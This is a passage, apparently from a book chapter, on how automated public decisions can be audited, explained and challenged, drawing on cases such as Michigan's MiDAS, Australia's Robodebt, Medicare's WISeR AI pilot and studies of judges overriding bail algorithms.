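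Two American studies show how much outsiders can learn from data. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues' study of racial disparity in Internal Revenue Service audits, described earlier, covered about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. The researchers estimated how likely each taxpayer was to be Black from their name and neighbourhood. They checked the method against voter records from North Carolina, where people state their race.

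They then used audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which measure underpayment even among people the agency doesn't suspect, to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. Looking for the largest amounts of unpaid tax would not have led to more audits of Black taxpayers. Looking for wrongly claimed tax credits, or trying to avoid audits that find nothing, tended to widen the gap. The disparity depended heavily on what the agency was trying to find. In 2023 the agency's commissioner acknowledged the disparity and announced far fewer postal audits of people who claim certain credits, including the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers.

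In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial risk score that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. At one large hospital, they compared the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients with their medical records. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify.

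The developer had trained the model to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for illness. Care for Black patients with the same illnesses cost less, partly because they had less access to it, so the model rated them as healthier. The model predicted cost well for both groups, so testing those predictions would have revealed little wrong. The researchers worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

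None of these audits required anyone to publish code, but each required access that an ordinary person doesn't have.

| Audit | Access it required |
|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Legal power to demand scorecards, enter the office and question staff |
| US tax audits | Confidential tax returns and audit records, but not the secret selection formula |
| Health-risk score | Scores, medical records and costs, and knowledge of what the model predicted |
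| Barach's hiring method | Permission to run altered applications through the software |

People are opaque too, and software can be made easier to check than they are, but that doesn't show that it is easier to check in practice. A secret system that nobody may test is no better than a secretive official. It can be worse, because a bad indicator affects every applicant in the country, not just the cases handled by one prejudiced official.

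### When opacity is itself a wrong

An audit can show that a system rarely makes mistakes, but Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people would still have a complaint if nobody explained its decisions to them. They can't easily leave the institutions they live under, so they need to be able to look after their own interests there. This requires knowing the rules well enough to plan, and knowing enough about past decisions to check whether officials applied the rules properly and to hold them to account. Vredenburgh calls this "informed self-advocacy". An institution that explains nothing prevents people from doing it, even if all its decisions are right.

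Suppose the agency correctly refuses Ruth and gives no reason. She won't know whether to get another scan, train for a desk job or apply again when she is older, since age counts under the rules. An audit of the whole system might protect her from a wrong decision better than an explanation would, but she still wouldn't know what to do next.

People's interest in an explanation has limits. Someone an agency picks at random for a check has little use for an explanation beyond the fact that the choice was random. And if the only explainable method would wrongly refuse thousands more people, those people could fairly object to losing their income so that others could understand a refusal. But a company that withholds an explanation merely to protect its profits, or an agency that can't give one because it kept no records, has a much weaker reason for leaving people unable to defend their interests.

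An explanation of how a decision arose may still fail to justify it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) draws on earlier work that treats an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, as different in kind from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. "The model gave you a high score partly because you are not Dutch" would have honestly explained the score to a parent in the Netherlands, but it would not have justified it. An agency can also offer a justification that hides the real explanation, by picking someone for a bad reason and then finding a lawful ground for refusing her. American courts guard against this by judging an agency on the grounds it gave at the time and distrusting reasons it supplies later.

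### What a decision record must hold

To check either the explanation or the justification, an auditor needs a record from the time of the decision. Brandes argues for ten questions that such a record must answer. For a decision about a person, with details of the software added, the record should hold:

- what the person asked for, and what was in doubt
- the evidence, in the form in which the software received it
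- who decided, and which version of the software took part, with what settings
- the software's output, how much of it the official saw, and any override
- the rule, and how it led to the result
- the result, and how long it lasts
- what the result does not establish (a high risk score, for example, is not a finding of fraud)
- what must stay true for the result to stand
- whether someone could repeat the decision, and which parts depended on judgement
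- where the person can challenge it, and on what grounds

To look for discrimination, an auditor has to compare people the system flagged with people it didn't, so the agency must keep records of both. She also needs to know what happened to them later, and to know or estimate which demographic group each person belongs to. Keeping this data can conflict with data protection, the reason the Dutch official gave for deleting his queries. An agency can reduce the conflict by storing the data separately and letting only auditors use it.

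A complete record can still be false. Brandes ran automatic checks on invented records and found that a false one could pass all of them, because the checks used only the record and couldn't compare it with what happened. An auditor needs outside evidence, such as a second log that the deciding office can't alter. Records are also often vague. Brandes examined 25 real statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts, and 18 contained no written explanation of why the item fell under the rule. The exact figure is uncertain because the sample was small and a language model did the first coding, which Brandes then checked.

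### What European law requires

A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract that would have cost about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the firm had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

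The firm could not avoid this just by claiming a trade secret. If it believed the information deserved protection, it had to show the information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh the firm's interest against the customer's. The same procedure would have given Loomis much of what he lacked, because someone independent could have examined the formula even if he never saw it.

That right covers decisions that software makes alone, though the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if another company relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers software that helps people decide. If a high-risk AI system is used in a decision that significantly affects someone, that person has a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The main duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027.

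The institution that used the system, not the company that built it, has to give this explanation. A Dutch official handling a flagged application could have told the parent only that the system had selected her. To give a better explanation under Article 86, an agency will have to get the information its staff need from its supplier, preferably before signing the contract.

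## What goes wrong when a decision cannot be challenged?

Suppose the agency tells Ruth Dacey that software recommended refusing her claim and accurately explains why. She reads the explanation and finds a mistake. The software used a record that listed her as able to sit for an hour, but her surgeon had written twenty minutes. She still won't get any money unless someone with the power to change the decision looks at the surgeon's note, and she needs that to happen before her savings run out.

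### The right to a hearing

The leading American case is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City could stop a person's welfare payments after an official reviewed the file, and it offered a full hearing only once the payments had stopped. The US Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because someone who loses welfare by mistake lacks "the very means by which to live" while he waits for a hearing. The city had to give people timely notice with reasons and let them speak and question hostile witnesses. The person deciding had to be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and explain the result.

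The Court required less for disability benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), letting Social Security stop a worker's payments before a hearing, partly because those benefits aren't based on financial need. Courts now weigh three things: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much extra procedure would reduce it, and the burden on the government. Congress has since allowed many people to keep their disability payments while they appeal, though they may have to repay them if they lose. This wouldn't help Ruth, a new applicant with no payments to keep.

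A hearing that examines an agency's software may cost far more than one claimant's benefit is worth, but it can expose a fault that harms thousands of others. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits software, and each rule affected everyone whose case it fitted. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that courts should count the wider gain from exposing such faults when they apply the *Mathews* test. An agency with accurate software could argue under that test that it needs fewer hearings because there are fewer mistakes to correct, and the wider gain is a reason to resist that argument. Citron also wanted agencies to record how the software reached each decision, and hearing officers to explain in detail how far they had relied on it.

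In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho held that the software formula the state used to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities was too unreliable to satisfy due process. Many of these adults had their budgets cut without an explanation they could use. The judge ordered the state to fix the formula and ensure that people had suitable help with their appeals.

### A more accurate system that leaves more people wronged

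How many people an institution wrongs depends on its mistakes and on how many of them it later corrects:

wrongful denials left standing = N × e × (1 − a × s)

- N is the number of decisions.
- e is the wrongful denial rate, the share of decisions that wrongly refuse someone.
- a is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal.
- s is the chance that such an appeal succeeds.

Multiplying a by s gives the share of wrongful denials that appeals correct, so the expression in brackets is the share that goes uncorrected. The numbers below are invented. They compare an old system, a more accurate one that is much harder to challenge, and the same accurate system if people appealed as often as they did under the old one. Each system makes 100,000 decisions, and 80% of appeals against wrongful denials succeed.

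| | Old system | New system, few appeals | New system, old appeal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denial rate (e) | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Share who appeal (a) | 40% | 2% | 40% |
| Wrongful denials | 10,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Corrected on appeal | 3,200 | 112 | 2,240 |
| Left standing | 6,800 | 6,888 | 4,760 |

The new system makes 3,000 fewer mistakes and still leaves 88 more people wrongly refused. This example depends on a very steep fall in appeals, because the new system would do better than the old one if just 3.6% of wrongly refused people appealed. A manager who counted reversals would see them drop from 3,200 to 112 and might wrongly conclude that the software rarely made mistakes.

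KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported that patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of the requests for treatment that private Medicare plans refused in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appeals at least partly succeeded. These figures don't give a or s directly, because nobody knows how many of the refusals were wrong, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The formula also leaves out wrongful approvals and the time people lose before they win an appeal.

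### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software looked for differences between what claimants and their employers had reported. It created some of those differences itself, because claimants reported earnings weekly, employers reported them quarterly, and MiDAS could spread a quarter's pay evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and truthfully reported no earnings after that. Spread over the quarter, her pay would come to $500 a week, so she would seem to have hidden $500 in every week she claimed.

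MiDAS then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer had reason to check. The questions didn't explain the suspicion. If she didn't answer within ten days, or the software marked her answers unsatisfactory, it recorded a finding of fraud. The claimants described the process this way in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit that a federal appeals court considered in 2019.

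The agency demanded the money back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, so someone accused of wrongly taking $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. People had 30 days to appeal, but some first learned of the accusation long after that, when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

Published accounts give very different numbers of false accusations, mainly because the agency reviewed its findings in stages:

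| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Share withdrawn | Withdrawn, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, software alone | 22,427 | 93% | 21,000 |
| Full review, software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Full review, staff took some part | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

The figures of 93% and "more than 20,000" come from the first review. The agency's full review, finished in 2017, covered both kinds of finding from October 2013 to August 2015, and the agency withdrew about 44,000 of them. The first row overlaps with the second, so adding all three rows would count many people twice. The percentages are shares of fraud findings, not of all unemployment claims, and some people cleared of fraud may still have received too much by mistake.

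The agency refunded about $21 million after its review. Grant Bauserman, whose tax refunds it had taken, sued in 2015 on behalf of others in his position. Michigan argued that they had sued too late, and later that they could not claim damages for a breach of the state constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected both arguments, the second only in 2022. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. The settlement covered only people who had lost money to the state's collection and met other conditions. There were about 3,000 of them, so most of the falsely accused were excluded.

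### Robodebt

Australia made much the same mistake on a larger scale. Its welfare payments depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, while the tax office's records show annual earnings. From 2015, under the scheme now known as Robodebt, the government divided a person's annual earnings by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a man earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost his job and claimed benefits from January to June. He correctly reported no earnings while he was on benefits. The government averages his earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. He therefore appears to have concealed A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights he was on benefits, and the government calculates a debt for benefits he was fully entitled to.

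Officials had used averaging before, but they had usually checked discrepancies and could require employers to hand over pay records. Under Robodebt, the government wrote to recipients, sometimes years later, and asked them to explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply or no longer had their payslips, it treated the average as their real income. This shifted the burden of proof from the government to the recipient. The government could also add a 10% fee, hand the debt to private collectors and seize tax refunds.

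Some people challenged their debts and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice. Decisions at that level of the tribunal were not public, so other recipients could not learn from them that they could make the same argument. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

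Robodebt wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A settlement in 2021 cancelled or refunded the debts and added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. In 2023, a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging did not fit the law, and that officials had misled the cabinet about the scheme. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts. The commission's 57 recommendations included a clear way to seek review whenever government automates decisions.

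### How much of this was the fault of AI?

A bookkeeper could have done the arithmetic for either scheme by hand. In both, officials chose to treat averages as evidence and a failure to reply as an admission of guilt. Better software would not have corrected those choices. Even an accurate fraud model could have done nearly as much damage to the innocent people it flagged if they had only ten days to disprove the accusation. The Dutch childcare model did use machine learning, but it too fed into rules that officials were already enforcing harshly.

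Automation still made a large difference, because checking suspicions by hand takes time, which limits how many people an office can accuse. Australian officials had made roughly 20,000 of these interventions a year, and Robodebt raised the number to about 20,000 a week. The government did not increase the staff who could hear people's answers to match. More capable AI could worsen this imbalance, for instance by writing a persuasive letter to every suspect. It could also reduce the imbalance by getting payslips from employers before anyone receives a letter.

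A law that forbade officials to conclude that someone owed a debt without evidence for each week would have stopped both schemes, whatever software they used. Blaming advanced AI for these cases would lead to the wrong rule, because a law that covered only machine learning would not have applied to either scheme.

### Medicare's experiment in 2026

Original Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, began a six-year trial called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) in six states. The trial covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can ask one of six private companies in advance whether Medicare will pay. If they don't,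 the company reviews the claim after the treatment, before Medicare pays. The companies use AI to compare each case with Medicare's existing rules.

Spending on skin substitutes is a real problem for CMS. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites KFF figures showing that average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes made up 83% of the $12.3 billion that Medicare spent on the selected services in 2024.

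The controversy is largely about how CMS pays the companies. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company that refuses a request that doesn't meet Medicare's rules can earn a share of what Medicare would typically have spent on the treatment. It earns nothing for an approval, and it loses the fee if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the refusal. Mondaq reports that a lawsuit by EFF puts the share at up to 20%. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme, puts it at up to 25%.

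A wrongful refusal is worth more to the company when it is harder to challenge, as a rough example with invented appeal rates shows. If a treatment costs $5,000 and the share is 20%, a refusal that stands earns the company $1,000. If one in ten patients challenges a wrongful refusal and 80% of those challenges succeed, the company keeps its fee in 92% of wrongful refusals (1 − a × s in the formula above), so each is worth $920 on average.

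CMS's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. CMS says it has countered this incentive. It audits decisions, cuts payments for inaccurate or late ones and can remove a company from the trial. Companies also pay for handling resubmissions, which doctors can make as often as they like. But EFF, which sued to obtain the programme's records, found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. A 10% cut would lower the $920 to $828. The cost of handling resubmissions and the fear of losing the contract may do more to restrain a company, but we can't tell how much from this rough example.

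CMS also requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. In Texas, the approval rate was 62% on the AI's assessment and 84% after human review, according to Mondaq's summary of EFF's complaint. If those figures are right, reviewers approved more than half of the requests that had initially failed. This suggests that they did more than confirm refusals, but also that the AI's assessment blocked many requests that should have been approved.

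The released records mostly cover the first three months of Medicare's AI pilot. Companies often missed the 72-hour limit for answering requests, and one request waited 83 days. Two companies alone refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. Innovaccer, the company handling requests there, had told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* explains that a later release showed CMS had questioned or sought corrective plans from at least four of the six companies. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) uses the pilot to argue for stronger legal limits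 on automated decisions by government.

These records are good evidence of delay and a rushed launch but much weaker evidence about the AI, because a high refusal rate could result from bad software or from many bad requests. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), CMS acted against Virtix over its operations, not the accuracy of its AI tools. TechTarget reports that a research letter in the medical journal JAMA found that use of the selected services fell by about 20% compared with other states, but the researchers could not tell whether patients had lost wasteful care or care they needed.

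Patients have clearer ways to challenge a refusal. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it and ask to discuss it with a clinician. But the same company decides again, and it earns its fee only if the refusal stands. Patients and doctors can formally appeal a denied claim, but there is normally no claim until after treatment. A patient who wants that appeal may therefore have to get treated first and risk paying for it, which is hard for someone without savings.

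Winning a challenge doesn't undo the delay either. Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington state with severe back pain, waited three weeks for a refusal and another four for the approval, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. His case would appear in the statistics as a corrected mistake. In Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, doctors in the same state say that challenges can take weeks and that the extra work has shifted costs onto their staff.

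CMS replies that the trial doesn't change what Medicare covers, and that it excludes emergencies and treatments where delay would be a substantial risk. CMS also says doctors can ask for an answer within two days if a patient's health is in serious danger, and it plans to exempt doctors whose requests consistently meet the rules. These are reasonable protections against dangerous delays, but they do less for a patient like Edgerly, whose painful condition may not have counted as urgent.

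### Why an explanation is not enough

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual explanations of an automated decision are too weak to let people contest it, although many researchers have hoped that explanations would make this possible. They separate contesting a decision from what computer scientists call recourse, which means showing someone how to get a different decision without disputing the first one, for instance by paying off a debt before reapplying for a loan. Someone who contests a decision claims that it was wrong about them in the first place.

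One common kind of explanation describes the smallest change that would have reversed the result. Suppose Ruth learns that the software would have approved her if she were 54 instead of 53. She may think that one year shouldn't change the answer. If she is right, one of the two results is wrong, but the explanation doesn't show which. The software could have been right to refuse her and wrong to approve an otherwise identical 54-year-old. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for explanations that estimate how much each fact raised or lowered the score, and for those that identify a set of facts sufficient for the result.

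They identify three kinds of evidence that give a decision-maker good grounds to reverse a decision. The simplest is a wrong fact, such as Ruth's hour of sitting, together with a test showing that the correct fact changes the result. So they want people to be able to see the data used about them and rerun the model with corrections. This would have helped many Robodebt recipients. A man who saw that the government had recorded him as earning A$1,000 in a fortnight when he had no job would have known at once what was wrong.

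When a decision cannot be challenged, there is also no way to correct it with evidence the model didn't have. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, she might produce dated drafts of it. The flag may have been reasonable given the information the software had, but the drafts show that she didn't cheat. Someone has to be able to take them into account even if the software has no field for them.

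The last kind is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. If 60 of 100 such models would refuse Ruth and 40 would approve her, at least 40 must be wrong about what her recorded facts justify, whichever answer is right. Unless the agency has a reason to prefer the model it used, the chance that this model is wrong about her is at least 40%. This is a strong reason for a fresh review of her case, though it doesn't show that she is entitled to the benefit. Freiesleben and colleagues want the comparison models drawn at random and without reference to the person's case, because an agency could otherwise choose models that all agree.

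### What makes a challenge real

Evidence is useful only if the institution has to respond to it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) says that a credible second look needs an accessible way to challenge the decision, impartial review and effective redress.

People need notice while they can still act on it. A message in an abandoned online account doesn't count, so an agency that plans to take someone's money should make sure she has received the accusation. It also matters whether she can insist on notice. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, distinguish an agency's duty from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but says this creates no enforceable right. A federal memo of April 2025 kept agencies' duties on appeal and human oversight but dropped an earlier requirement to notify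 people, so a person may be able to appeal against a use of AI that nobody has to tell her about.

The institution has to give reasons specific enough for a person to answer. Someone told "your income does not match our records" has to look through years of payslips, but if she is told "we recorded A$1,000 for the fortnight ending March 14", she can check that fortnight. The institution should also have to prove its accusation, because some people will have lost their records through no fault of their own.

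The reviewer must be able to reverse the decision and have no stake in upholding it. A company that loses a fee when it reverses a decision has such a stake, even if its clinicians are conscientious. Ruth's reviewer should also read the original medical records, not just the software's summary.

Benefits should continue during the appeal, and the agency should not collect a disputed debt. If 100 people keep $1,000 a month through a four-month appeal and 80 of them win, the agency pays $320,000 that it owed anyway and $80,000 to people who turn out not to qualify. It may never recover much of the $80,000, and some people with weak cases will appeal to get four more months of payments. Quick hearings reduce both problems. A new applicant like Ruth has no payments to continue, so she needs a firm deadline, perhaps with a temporary payment if the agency misses it. For WISeR, CMS could treat a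 request as approved when a company misses the 72-hour limit, so that the company bears the consequences of delay instead of the patient.

Finally, a successful appeal should lead the institution to look for everyone harmed by the same fault. This matters most when few people appeal. In the invented example, the new system wrongly refused 7,000 people and corrected only 112 of those decisions. If half the mistakes came from one faulty rule, and a single successful appeal led the agency to find and reverse them all, the number of uncorrected refusals would fall from 6,888 to 3,444. People too ill or frightened to appeal would benefit from someone else's appeal. Finding others harmed by the same fault is easier with software than with human examiners, who rarely make the same mistake in thousands of cases. But the agency can find them only if it has kept proper records of its decisions.

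## Does it help to leave the final decision to a human?

Many institutions respond to worries about AI by promising that a person will make the final decision. If software recommends refusing Ruth Dacey's claim, the claim is refused only if an examiner agrees. He is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, consider facts it doesn't have, show mercy where the rules allow and take responsibility for the result.

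Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict or set conditions on decisions that software makes alone. Fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that these policies rarely cite evidence that people can perform the required oversight.

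### Catching mistakes

Suppose the software gets 10 of every 100 claims wrong. An examiner who accepts every recommendation leaves all 10 mistakes in place. An examiner who overrules 10 recommendations at random will, on average, correct one mistake and introduce nine, so 18 people end up with the wrong decision. Overruling the software reduces mistakes only if more than half of the overruled recommendations were wrong. The examiner therefore has to find claims on which the software is more than five times as likely as usual to be wrong.

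Automation bias makes human oversight harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels an AI system had suggested. They corrected wrong labels less often when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

People don't accept all AI advice, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Most people in both groups resisted plainly wrong advice, but an omission, like the surgeon's note missing from Ruth's summary, is much harder to spot.

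Bias is also hard for a reviewer to see, because each biased recommendation can look reasonable by itself. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Those advised by a system that discriminated were as likely to follow it as those advised by a system designed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, according to a summary by EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's in-house policy research team. Changing the software therefore did more to reduce discrimination than having a professional check it. In an American experiment with simulated AI advice, reported in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants choosing whom to interview from candidates with equal credentials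 also followed the racial bias in the recommendations.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

The best evidence on overrides by real officials comes from bail hearings in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) asked whether judges there made better decisions than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. The details come from their 2023 working paper, which covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw scores for the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, along with a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

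Like the New York simulation, the study held the release rate fixed so that lenient judges would not look worse just for releasing more people. But it did this separately for each judge. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, the researchers asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who disagreed with the algorithm only about how many people to release would do exactly as well as it did, so any difference must come from disagreement about which people are risky.

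Some of those 80 defendants will have been in jail, which raises the selective labels problem again. As in New York, the shift system matched judges and defendants more or less at random. Among defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They then extended the trend to the point where a judge would release everyone in that group. Many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants, so the researchers didn't have to extend the trend far.

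About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the true share could plausibly be as low as 40%. The results were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crimes, so caring more about violence than about missed court dates doesn't seem to explain the judges' worse results.

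The Dane County trial's results were more favourable to its judge, partly because the formula there recommended cash bail too readily. Comparing judges and algorithm at equal release rates removes that advantage. The mid-Atlantic judges also had little chance to learn anything from the defendant, because they generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The mid-Atlantic study is therefore strong evidence against hurried overrides and weaker evidence against a judge who has time to investigate.

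The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree did not predict which judges would beat the algorithm, but former police officers were less likely to do so. The difference seems to lie in how judges used information the algorithm did not have, such as the mentions of mental illness in some defendants' reports. In a survey, the judges who beat the algorithm said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic facts such as race.

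The weaker judges also reacted to events that had little bearing on the defendant in front of them. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in results. They also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. So some humans do use facts that the system lacks, but most judges in this city made the decisions noisier.

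### How a recommendation changes the blame

An official may also follow or reject advice because of what will happen to him if he is wrong. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates this motive from the effect of the information in the advice. Kentucky scored defendants on a 12-question checklist and could tell judges whether the result was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law left the scores unchanged but added a recommendation that judges release defendants with low or moderate scores without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. Judges could still refuse by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

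Before the law, 90% of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges granted lenient bail in only 32% of cases. Albright compared defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk, who received the new recommendation, with those just above it, who did not, and measured how the gap in lenient bail between the two groups changed after the law took effect. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had already used in about 80% of cases, so she adjusted for that change. The recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 30–40% in these marginal cases.

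Judges who already knew the risk level learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation, so Albright thinks it changed the consequences they would face for a mistake. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the public can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A cautious judge therefore has a reason to be harsh. Once the legislature has recommended release, it shares the blame if the released defendant commits a crime.

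In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge requires money if

p × B > q × D

- p is the chance that the defendant misses court or is arrested again if released.
- B is the blame the judge expects for a release that goes wrong.
- q is the chance that a demand for money keeps the defendant in jail.
- D is the cost to the judge of being seen to jail someone.

Suppose q is 50%, D is 1 and B is 10. The judge then requires money from anyone whose risk is above 5%. If the recommendation halves the blame, the threshold rises to 10%. A defendant with an 8% risk is then released without paying, although neither his risk nor the judge's estimate of it has changed.

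Albright never observed blame directly. Judges may also have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or may have treated the recommendation as a default that takes effort to reject. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models the second possibility, in which departing from a recommendation is itself a burden. Any of these explanations would worry someone who relies on a human to check software. If the software recommends refusing Ruth, the examiner can point to the recommendation if he refuses her, but may have to defend an approval alone. The pressure to follow a recommendation helped Kentucky's defendants because the recommendation was lenient, but it would work against Ruth.

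### Are people and AI better together?

Bail is only one kind of decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed alone and together. To compare different tasks, the researchers expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, a measure called Hedges' *g*. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

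People with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better alone, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations.

One set of experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, shows the pattern clearly:

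| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. People identifying birds could often tell when the AI was wrong, but people judging hotel reviews did little better than chance on their own, so they had no sound basis for rejecting the AI's advice.

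Most of those experiments used older predictive systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found similar results. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

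People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. But it fits the Colorado child-protection trial, in which software summarised a family's past and social workers concentrated on the new allegation. In the more common arrangement, the software decides the whole question and a person then decides it again. As software improves, more decisions will resemble the hotel reviews, and an institution that insists on a human decision will more often lose some accuracy.

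It may have good reasons to accept that. These experiments usually have a known right answer, whereas Ruth's examiner may have to decide what counts as steady work. The human could also be there for reasons an accuracy score does not measure, most commonly mercy and responsibility.

### Mercy and responsibility

A judge who can overrule a harsh recommendation can show mercy, but many judges use the same power to be harsher. In several American jurisdictions that Green reviews, judges often overruled recommendations to release, and they tended to treat Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same score. Experiments with judges, law students and the public also found that seeing a risk score made people give more weight to risk relative to other considerations, so a judge may think less about a defendant's remorse after seeing one. An institution that wants its officials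 to be merciful could let them reduce a penalty but not increase it.

A person who signs a decision can answer for it, but may also be blamed for failures they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in 2019 that operators can become "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame and protect the technology and those who chose it.

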